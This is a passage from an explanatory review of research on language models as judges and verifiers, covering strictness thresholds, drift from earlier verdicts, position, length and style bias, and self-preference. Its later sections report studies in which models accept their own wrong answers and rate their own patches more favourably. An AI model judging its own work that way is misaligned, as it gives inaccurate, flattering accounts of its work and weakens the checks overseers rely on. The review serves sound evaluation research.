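The benefit depends on the checker's starting threshold. When the two Qwen models could reason step by step before answering, their false rejection rates in a fresh conversation fell to about 6%. The audit and repair still moved the threshold, lowering false rejections by 1.3 and 1.1 points compared with the filler, but the average accuracy on correct and wrong solutions no longer improved. Dong and colleagues found the same dependence when they made models more willing to act, with accuracy rising where a model had been too reluctant and falling where it had been too willing.

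Developers can also change strictness on purpose. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) did so by altering Qwen3-8B's internal activations on the same mathematics benchmark. When pushed towards strictness, the model redid an algebraic expansion it had previously copied and caught the mistake. It no longer rejected a correct solution for using a decimal approximation when pushed towards leniency.

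### Drift from earlier messages

These results seem to conflict with the largest study of how earlier messages affect judgments. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) used 84,088 calls to ask 12 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, whether a program was ready for production, a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each question came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 similar questions with answers already filled in, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

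The earlier messages changed a model's most common answer in 15.3% of cases. The average shift was only about five percentage points, but it was larger on questions where the model's answers had varied in fresh conversations. Five earlier questions had about as much effect as fifty.

Temkit describes the shift as a drift towards the tone of the conversation, with negative histories having about 1.5 times the effect of positive ones. If so, a checker that has just reported an error should be more likely to flag the next solution. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested this with earlier solutions that did contain an error. For Ministral, these lowered false rejections by a further 4.1 to 5.9 points compared with the ordinary audits and repairs at all five wordings, whereas drift towards a negative tone would have raised them.

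The results for the other two models are inconclusive. Qwen3.6-27B ended 37 of its 50 supposed repairs by declaring the solution correct, so it had hardly any history of negative verdicts to drift towards. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the extra reduction was clear with only one wording.

The direction of Temkit's effect is also uncertain. The paper defines its score as the change in the share of answers that match the history, so a negative score after mostly "no" answers should mean fewer "no" answers. Temkit reports a score of −0.11 in that condition but interprets it as a move towards "no". In a separate measurement on code review, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B both became more likely to answer "yes" after either kind of history, including the mostly "no" one, which supports reading the score as a move away from "no".

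If the same is true of the other models, a run of earlier judgments makes a checker more approving whatever their tone, and the two studies agree more than they seem to. This wouldn't fully explain the results for Ministral. Compared with a fresh conversation, its false rejections fell by 10.3 points after ordinary episodes in which it had reported an error, but showed no clear change after ordinary episodes in which it had found nothing wrong.

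Mazaheri and Mazaheri don't settle on a mechanism. The content of the repair mattered for the two Qwen models but not for Ministral, for which having reported an error mattered most. Leniency towards one's own work is an unlikely explanation, since attributing the earlier audit to the checker rather than to another model made almost no difference.

### What to leave out of the prompt

Temkit recommends starting a new conversation for every item, which removes the influence of earlier verdicts, whatever its direction. Where that is impractical, mixing items that are likely to pass with items that are likely to fail at least prevents long runs of the same answer. Chen and colleagues suggest removing or summarising worker traces before a susceptible checker sees them, and always labelling the evidence.

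Removing text can also remove useful information. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain of six agents and had an auditor work out from their reports where a defect had entered. Each report of a problem included a line naming the step that the agent suspected. Deleting that line raised the auditor's accuracy from 4% to 45% when no agent had named the right step, but lowered it from 71% to 56% when at least one had.

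By these figures, deleting the line is worthwhile if the agents all miss the right step more than about 26% of the time. In this simulation, they all missed it in 59.5% of cases. When Arslan repeated the test with a software delivery pipeline, the deletion helped even more where the agents were wrong and did no measurable harm where they were right.

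## Order, length and style in side-by-side comparisons

In a typical pairwise comparison, the checker receives a question and two answers labelled A and B, and outputs "A", "B" or "tie". One answer has to come first, and each is part of the context in which the checker judges the other. In the swap test mentioned earlier, a checker that outputs "A" in both orders has chosen by position, because A was a different answer each time.

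This test gives two measures. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer after the swap. Net lean is how much more often the judge picks the first answer than the second. A judge that picks whichever answer is shown first on 20% of pairs, and whichever is shown second on another 20%, has no net lean, but its verdict depends on order in 40% of pairs.

### The 2023 tests

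Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the swap test deliberately hard in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, then asked three judges to choose between the two similar answers.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first | Favoured the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 24% | 75% | 0% |
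| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 50% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 30% | 5% |

Part of Claude-v1's bias was towards the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, it favoured the first answer only 11% of the time and the second 29%. All three judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

To test length bias, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the new version before the original. A five-item list thus became a ten-item list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time.

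Zheng and colleagues dealt with position bias by declaring a winner only if the same answer won in both orders, and a tie otherwise. Many later evaluations copied this rule.

### Five judges from 2024 and 2025

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared nine debiasing strategies, including a plain baseline prompt, across five judges and three benchmarks. The judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the experiments ran between April and June 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

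One benchmark had 375 artificial pairs of answers, most designed so that an unbiased judge should declare a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge picks one kind of answer minus the share on which it picks the other. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores +1 for length.

| Judge | Length bias | Picked the complete answer over a truncated one | Style bias (markdown over plain prose) |
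|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

Position bias was 0.04 or less for every judge. Soumik calls this negligible and suggests that better instruction tuning explains it. But the answers in each position pair were identical, and the judges of 2023 already handled such pairs perfectly, so the result isn't evidence of progress. When the answers differed, the same five judges responded to order. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, the swap-and-tie rule produced 33 to 69 more ties than the baseline, so order affected at least 8% to 17% of the verdicts.

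The length pairs compare a short answer, 64 words on average, with an expanded one of 178 words that was meant to elaborate without adding facts. A judge might still prefer the longer answer because it seems more thorough. Soumik therefore added a control that compares 25 comprehensive answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length, so that the longer answer is better. A judge that only rewards length should pick the longer answer in both tests, while one that rewards completeness should pick it only in the control.

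GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 fit the second description. The control is less informative for the other three judges, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would also get 100%. The expansion test is also small, and Claude's −0.12 is a difference of six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so the longer answer wasn't the padded one.

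Style bias was the largest effect for every judge except Llama, whose length bias was slightly larger. Each style pair presented the same content in markdown, with headings and bullet points, and in plain prose, and judges saw each pair in both orders. Markdown may be easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer also chose between the two versions of 30 pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73% to 97% for the other four judges. Two people are a weak baseline, especially when one of them designed the study. The bias was also strongest where structure is most useful. Claude's score was +1.00 for mathematics and factual questions but 0.00 for creative writing. Some of the preference may therefore be reasonable, but not all of it.

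### What each remedy gained

The three most important remedies are order swapping, reasoning-first prompting and a combined prompt. Order swapping applies the tie rule from 2023. Reasoning-first prompting requires the judge to analyze the answers step by step before giving a verdict. The combined prompt asks for that analysis plus scores on five criteria, and is run in both orders with the same tie rule. Each table cell gives the judge's agreement with human labels, first on MT-Bench and then on LLMBar, a set of adversarial pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

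| Judge | Baseline | Order swapping | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% / 83.5% | 66.7% / 76.0% | 66.2% / 83.5% | 65.5% / 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% / 74.0% | 58.8% / 70.0% | 65.2% / 87.0% | 69.5% / 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% / 73.4% | 66.5% / 62.3% | 65.4% / 76.4% | 65.7% / 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% / 66.5% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 66.0% / 70.5% | 69.5% / 53.5% |
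| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% / 80.0% | 68.2% / 78.5% | 65.5% / 83.0% | 71.0% / 81.0% |

On MT-Bench, the combined prompt raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, Flash's by 7.5 and Llama's by 4.5, with no clear gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. Soumik's main finding is that Flash, a cheaper model, outperformed the frontier judges. But Flash led Claude by only six pairs out of 400, so it is safer to conclude that it did about as well at roughly a fifteenth of the cost.

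Order swapping helped a little on MT-Bench and hurt every judge on LLMBar, mostly because of how the two benchmarks treat ties. People declared a tie on 24% of the MT-Bench pairs, while every judge except Claude did so on only 3% or 4%, so the extra ties from swapping were often right. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, which makes any tie a mistake. Under the swap rule, a judge is correct on LLMBar only if it picks the better answer in both orders, so it can't do better than it did in either order alone and will usually do worse. GPT-4o's loss of 11 points suggests that its verdict depended on order for about a fifth of the LLMBar pairs.

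Another scoring method would hide the loss. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives half a point for a tie. When a judge contradicts itself after the order is swapped, one of its two verdicts is right, so half a point is about what a single run would earn on average.

They also found that the second run is more useful if the judge's probabilities from both orders are averaged before picking a winner. Suppose a judge gives answer X a 90% chance of being better when X comes first, and 40% when it comes second. Under the tie rule, these are contradictory verdicts, but the average is 65% in favour of X. Averaging raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known preferred answer, and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. The method needs access to the model's probabilities,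 not only its text.

Evidence is mixed on whether judges do better when they reason before giving a verdict. Reasoning first helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal, and it reduced style bias in Claude (from 0.68 to 0.49) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 0.76 to 0.60). But Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and three small models scored answers more accurately without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. They attribute this to judges committing to one line of argument, which erases slight preferences. Reasoning also made severe position bias more common. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges and found that asking for reasons mainly helped three weak models that otherwise often failed to return a usable verdict. Of the other nine, six got worse with this request when they judged all the criteria in one call.

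No remedy reliably reduced length bias. Under the combined prompt, length bias grew for four of Soumik's five judges, and GPT-4o's rose from −0.04 to +0.28. Most of the same judges also agreed more with people, perhaps because people also tend to choose longer answers.

### Tests where position still matters

In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models compare spoken replies in conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the reply listed first by 4.7 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. That would be about +0.05 on Soumik's scale, so the two studies differ less in the size of the bias they found than in how they describe it. The speech judges also preferred longer replies, by 4.1 points for Gemini, 14.2 for GPT-4o Realtime and 17.3 for Qwen-Omni-Turbo. Du and colleagues conclude that model judges overvalue length, but people preferred longer replies by 12.9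 points, which is more than Gemini did and only slightly less than the other two.

Other tests found much larger position effects. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), also about speech, one specialised judge was 29 points more accurate when the correct recording was in the position it favoured. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on news summaries depended on order for 908 pairs. In 794 of them it picked whichever summary came second in both orders, and in one it picked whichever came first.

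Mikhailov and colleagues published the closest check on the lead case in November 2026. They used 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and included three of the same judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 again had almost no net lean, and about 87% of their verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards the first answer by 0.19, and only 71% of its verdicts stayed the same. Qwen3-32B had a net lean of −0.01, but about a third of its verdicts changed, so net lean alone isn't enough to measure the effect of order. GPT-5 leaned slightly towards the second answer (−0.07).

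### Why the estimates differ

Much of the variation depends on how close the two answers are. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, and used human ratings to measure the gap within each pair. On the readability task, GPT-5.4-mini kept 96% of its verdicts after the order was swapped when the gap was large, but only 66% when it was small. They argue that a reversal on a close pair amounts to a tie and does little harm to a ranking. Overall, Gemma 3 4B kept only 22% of its verdicts and GPT-5.4-nano kept 78%, yet their final rankings matched the human one about equally well.

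Closeness also explains why frontier judges can look unstable. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Even the most stable judges reversed about a quarter of their verdicts. Zheng and colleagues' 2023 test also compared very close answers, both from the same model. Comparing GPT-4's 65% consistency on that test with GPT-5's 83% on answers from different models therefore can't show how much judges have improved.

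The task can reverse the direction of position bias. When swapping the two texts changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the model had favoured the first text 97% of the time on readability but only 3% on student essays. GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the first answer in Mikhailov and colleagues' test but strongly towards the second on the news summaries in *BayesJudge*. A position correction estimated on one task could therefore worsen results on another. On a set of long creative texts, GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders 78.7% of the time, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026).

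Length estimates depend even more on the metric. Soumik counts any preference between answers that should tie. Mikhailov and colleagues subtract the rate at which people choose the longer answer from the judge's rate, and *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) compares a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer and when it is shorter. Of the three shared judges, Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest length bias on the first two metrics, but the other two swapped places. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a strong length bias in the lead case (+0.40) and Claude Sonnet 4 a slight bias towards brevity, but relative to people, Gemini chose the longer answer only 2.8 points more often and Claude 6.6 points more often. Padding probably explains some of this difference, since a longer answer from a different model, unlike a padded one, may contain more useful content. When judging overall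 quality, the 12 judges on average chose the longer answer about as often as people did when the lengths were similar, and 9.1 points more often when one answer was at least twice as long.

Position bias can also make a judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. Researchers often fit a model to estimate this sensitivity, and *OSCAR* (2026) shows that the estimate is too low when the model leaves out position. If most pairs are close in quality, the estimate is about 1 − D² times the true value, where D is the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the probability that it picks the second. For a judge that picks the first 73% of the time, D is 0.46 and the estimate is about 79% of the true value. In another example with the same position effect, the better answer was shown second in 60% of the comparisons, and the estimate fell to 53% of the true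 value.

### What carries over to a single claim

When a model verifies a single claim, there is no second answer, so position bias between answers can't occur and swapping their order isn't possible. The order of the possible verdicts can still matter, and order also matters in debates, where one side has to speak first.

Length and style could affect the verdict on a single claim by shifting the checker's threshold for accepting it. A checker that favors long, well-formatted text would have a higher false acceptance rate on polished wrong claims and a higher false rejection rate on terse correct ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from medicine. Answers to clinical questions that were twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher and scored 0.59 points more on a rubric, after adjusting for position and the model that wrote them. However, longer medical answers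 may contain more of what the rubric rewards, and judges that rank several answers may not score each one independently. A direct test would give a checker the same correct and wrong claims in short and padded versions and compare both error rates.

Bias scores from pairs don't convert into those rates, because general leniency cancels out when two answers are compared.

A model can reason first or use a reference solution when it checks a single claim, as well as when it compares two answers. Zheng and colleagues tested both methods on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, 6 when it reasoned first and 3 when it had a reference solution. Wrong answers had sometimes misled it on problems it could solve when asked separately.

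Google recommends a more general audit for model judges, which Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes in three parts:

- Score the same output several times and measure how much the results vary.
- Compare the judge with human experts, using a statistic that corrects for chance agreement.
- Use several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by running at least two different models on the same output.

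The first check would miss a stable bias, since a judge that always picks the first answer gives repeatable results. The second would expose a lenient checker that looks accurate only because most of the test items are valid. Mikhailov and colleagues found evidence against one part of the third, giving each criterion its own call. Agreement with people barely changed when the judge returned only a verdict, and it fell for all 12 judges when they also had to give reasons.

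## Models judging their own claims

A model judging a pairwise comparison may also be biased towards an answer it wrote. The same can happen when a model judges a single claim of its own, and developers often ask models to check work they have just produced. Self-preference means judging one's own output more favourably than its quality warrants. A model that chooses its own answer because it is better doesn't show self-preference, and much of the research since 2024 has tried to distinguish the two cases.

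### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles, then compared their summaries with those written by the other models and by people. In separate prompts, the researchers asked each model which summary was better and which one it had written, without revealing who wrote either. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

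Nobody had rated the quality of these summaries, so the researchers tested for bias indirectly. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged the same pairs by the same standard, the rate at which GPT-4 preferred its own summaries and the rate at which GPT-3.5 preferred its own should add up to 100%. The total was higher, so at least one of the models was biased towards its own summaries, unless the two had different standards for a good summary.

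To test whether models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After this further training on 500 articles, both were more than 90% accurate. A model's preference for its own summaries increased roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them.

Two checks support a causal reading. The judges slightly preferred summaries written before the fine-tuning, which suggests that better summaries didn't cause the better recognition. Models that the researchers trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, also fit the same linear trend. But Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove cause. Their fine-tuning also made the models more confident whenever they chose between two summaries, which could have strengthened both scores.

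A model could also favour its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a paper first released in 2024, propose that models favour familiar text, which they measure by perplexity. A language model gives each successive token (a word or part of one) a probability, and for a text of N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of token i given everything before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Lower values mean more predictable text, and a model's own writing tends to score low because the model builds it from tokens it considers likely.

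Wataoka and colleagues first measured the bias against human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4's judgments matched people's votes 94.5% of the time when people preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This 52-point gap was the largest among eight models, and three of the others had negative gaps. But this measure probably exaggerates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so the rest would include a larger share of close calls and eccentric votes. Even an impartial judge would agree with people less often on those.

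The researchers then compared verdicts with perplexity for six open models. Four favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, these four chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers, which suggests that their preference came from familiarity rather than authorship.

Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, so they couldn't test the perplexity explanation on it. They also didn't vary an answer's perplexity while keeping its content fixed, so the bias may come from something correlated with perplexity, such as a conventional style. The familiarity and self-recognition accounts are compatible, because a model could recognise its own text by its familiarity.

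### Whether the preference is deserved

The main objection to both studies is that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Much less bias remains under the stricter controls for answer quality.

One way is to compare answers that people rated equally. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and score all 5,364 answers on six qualities, including correctness and conciseness. Three trained annotators scored the same answers. The researchers then fitted a regression:

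judge's score = judge's baseline + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias + adjustment for the quality being scored + error

The baseline and slope account for judges that are generally stricter or more lenient than people. The self-bias term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family term only when a related model did. Self-bias therefore measures how much higher a judge scores its own answer than an unrelated model's answer with the same human score.

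Self-preference was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B, which gave itself lower scores mainly for faithfulness to the source. The effects were around 0.02, on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. This is small, but about the size of the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could determine which of them ranks higher.

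This method depends on the accuracy of the human scores. If GPT-4o detects real strengths in its own answers that annotators miss, the regression attributes the difference to self-bias. The annotators' agreement beyond chance was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect), although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar estimates when they replaced the human scores with those of models from other families. They used 90% confidence intervals, so with nine judges, about one finding of bias could be expected by chance.

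Questions with known answers avoid the problem of noisy ratings. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families judge their own answers against those of seven other models. The tasks were mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test, and short programs. When the strong models preferred their own answers, they were usually right to do so. When exactly one of two mathematics answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B or Llama 3.3 70B chose its own, that answer was correct about 97% of the time.

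When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own wrong answer against another model's correct one, it chose its own in 86% of cases in mathematics, 73.5% on MMLU and 63% in programming. The 86% is an average that gives seven opponents equal weight. The rate was 100% against each of the five weaker opponents, which must rarely have solved a problem that Qwen got wrong, but 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. In mathematics, reasoning before the verdict reduced the rate from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 71% to 56% for Qwen2.5-32B.

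When a model prefers its own wrong answer to another model's correct one, self-preference is only one possible explanation. Suppose a model answers B to a question whose correct answer is C, then chooses B over another model's C. It may choose B because it wrote that answer, or because the error that led it to B also affects its comparison. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to judge answers to it, whoever wrote them.

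### A control for hard questions

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They kept the question and the correct answer but replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Self-preference is then

P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for the other model's wrong answer).

They applied this to four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery and Chen. For tasks without a single right answer, they had other language models decide which answer was better. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance.

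The 89.6% mostly reflects how much the older measure overstated the bias. A judge that guessed at random would choose its own wrong answer half the time, and the control would correctly remove all of that. The average also counts results that fell below zero as reductions of more than 100%. If those are capped at 100%, the average reduction is about 85%. Either way, it hides large differences between judges:

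| Judge and task | Wrong or inferior answers | Average probability of voting for its own | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 20 | 54% | +20 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 50 | 62% | +19 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 50 | 21% | −4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 58 | 65% | +23 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 145 | 36% | +0.3 points |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 59 | 49% | −18 points |

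The last row conflicts with the 2024 finding on the same kind of summaries. GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for an inferior summary by another author. That result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were inferior, since news summaries have no answer key.

The judge's belief in a particular wrong answer doesn't seem to explain all of the remaining bias. When Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, they got similar but less certain results. The wording or style of argument probably explains part of the rest. Under this control, asking the judge to reason first no longer reliably reduced the bias, and it increased the bias of some Qwen models.

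Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference. On MMLU, the excess rose steadily through the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model. However, each model was tested only on the questions it had got wrong, so the question sets differed. The questions the largest model gets wrong may be those whose wrong answers are most plausible.

According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a related study by Jinming Yang and colleagues, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), gave 20 models pairs of answers designed to be equal in quality, so that any preference would count as bias. More capable models weren't less biased, and by some comparisons they were more biased. Scoring several criteria separately reduced the bias by about 31.5% on average.

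Tech Times also says that greater ability can worsen the bias, but a correlation between models doesn't show that improving a model would make it more biased. The method also depends on the answers being equally good, because if a capable judge detects a small difference in quality, its correct choice looks like bias.

### Six models and their mistakes on medical images

*Verification Mirage* had models judge one claim at a time, whereas the judges in the studies of right and wrong answers above chose between two. It tested six small open models that can read images: Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 4 E4B, Phi-4-Multimodal, MedGemma 1.5 4B, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. Using medical images from five datasets, each model answered questions such as which organ or disease an image showed. In a new conversation, the same model then saw the image, the question and its own answer, and judged whether the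 answer was correct.

The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average. The paper's results by dataset give a slightly higher average of 72.9% and imply a false rejection rate of about 16%. These two rates correspond to a d′ of only 0.4 and a c of +0.8, so the models could barely tell their right answers from their wrong ones and leaned strongly towards acceptance. Medical images seem especially hard to check, since false acceptance rates in a smaller comparison of five models were 22 to 34 points lower on general images.

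This first experiment can't show whether the models were lenient with themselves or with everyone. In a second one, all six models judged 20,394 wrong answers written by all six, without being told who had written them. Simply comparing acceptance rates could mislead, because some checkers are more lenient than others and some models make more plausible mistakes. The researchers therefore fitted a logistic regression to the 122,364 verdicts:

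log-odds of acceptance = checker + author + dataset + own-answer effect + question and answer effects

The odds are the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection. The checker term measures a checker's general leniency, and the author term measures how readily checkers accept a given model's mistakes. Other terms account for some questions and answers being easier to accept than others, and for a particular checker having trouble with a particular question. The own-answer effect is the extra leniency that remains, after accounting for these terms, when the checker and author are the same model.

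All six models had a clear own-answer effect:

| Checker | Odds of accepting its own wrong answer, relative to others' |
|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.3 times |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.4 times |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.2 times |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.4 times |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.4 times |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 8.5 times |

Odds ratios can sound larger than the differences in acceptance rates they describe. If a checker accepted half of other models' comparable wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.3 would mean it accepted about 70% of its own wrong answers, and 8.5 would mean about 90%.

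The models also favoured their own correct answers. In a further test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they were on average 17.6 points more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, and 10.5 points more likely to accept a correct one. This leniency increased false acceptances but also prevented some false rejections. The 7.1-point difference between the two effects was statistically significant, but much of it came from Gemma, and the other five models averaged only 3.3 points. The evidence that models favour their own answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are especially lenient with their own errors.

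The medical regression also doesn't separate the effect of having written an answer from the effect of already accepting it. A model recently accepted its own wrong answer, while another model's wrong answer may contradict the one it would have given. Roytburg and colleagues addressed this by comparing identical wrong answers, but the medical regression didn't. Its odds ratios may therefore mostly measure how consistently a model makes the same mistake. The medical paper doesn't settle the cause, but mentions shared blind spots and answer style as possibilities.

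### Why solving the problem again rarely helps

A common way to stop a checker from being swayed by an answer is to hide the answer and have the model solve the problem again. In the medical study, the new answer matched the original mistake or was compatible with it in 79% of cases, and was correct in only about 8%.

A second attempt can catch a random slip, but it uses the same model, image and question as the first. If the model misreads a certain kind of shadow, it will probably do so again. Agreement between the two attempts is then weak evidence that the answer is right. A checker that accepted any answer the second attempt agreed with passed 90% of wrong answers, while one that was just asked whether the answer was correct passed 73%.

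Giving the checkers better access to the image didn't help much either. When the researchers replaced an image with a similar one, the checkers still accepted between two thirds and three quarters of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and only a slightly higher share of the correct ones. On a set of images with known regions of interest, marking the relevant region or cropping to it made the checkers stricter but didn't clearly improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

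Information was more useful when it could decide between the possible answers. In another test, five models checked claims such as whether a region lay to the left or right of an image's centre. They were correct in 48% of attempts without extra information and 44% when told the region's vertical position, which is irrelevant to that question. When told its horizontal position, they were correct in only 57%, even though that information settles the question. Some replies contained no usable verdict, but only 60% of those with one were correct.

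The study's proposed remedy, MirageCheck, tries to obtain this kind of decisive evidence from the image itself. It rechecks only the answers that the model has already accepted, in three steps:

1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. It then turns the disagreement between the two answers into a neutral question about the image. If one answer located a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, for example, the question might be which lung contains the shadow.
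2. **Measure.** In a new conversation, the model sees only the image and this question, and records what it observes.
3. **Bind.** The model reads the observation and the two answers in random order, without the image, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The original answer stays accepted only if the model picks it.

The second answer thus determines what to look for, but doesn't count as a vote. Averaged over the six models and five datasets, the published results convert as follows:

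| Method | False acceptance | False rejection | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 73% | 16% | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| Solving again without seeing the answer | 90% | 5% | 0.4 | +1.4 |
| Describing the image before seeing the answer | 59% | 26% | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 38% | 0.6 | 0.0 |

MirageCheck can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse, so it was bound to raise the false rejection rate, which more than doubled. False acceptances fell mainly because the threshold became stricter, though there was also a modest gain in sensitivity. On the hardest dataset, MedXpert-QA, the average of the accuracy on right answers and the accuracy on wrong answers was 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

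The stricter threshold may still be worth having. About 59% of the models' initial answers were wrong, so by the rule given earlier for weighing the two kinds of error, MirageCheck is worth using if a missed error is at least half as harmful as a false rejection, a condition easily met in medicine. MirageCheck also kept accuracy from falling when the models repeatedly revised their answers using their own verdicts. After five rounds, accuracy had fallen from 41.2% to 38.6% with the ordinary check but was almost unchanged, at 41.3%, with MirageCheck.

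### Work in the model's own turn

The medical checkers judged each answer in a new conversation, but many coding agents review their work in the conversation where they produced it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, rate the same work to measure the effect of this difference. The work appeared either in a user's message in a new conversation or in the model's own earlier turn. In a third version, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply.

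Ratings generally became more favourable when the work was in the model's own turn. For patches to real software projects, the researchers compared the ratings with the results of the projects' tests using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). AUROC fell from 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation to 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier turn and 0.89 when the model rated it in the same reply.

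In the textbook signal detection model, those values correspond to a d′ of about 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7. The models had therefore become worse at telling working patches from broken ones, because ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones. The traces and past repairs described earlier, by contrast, mainly moved the threshold.

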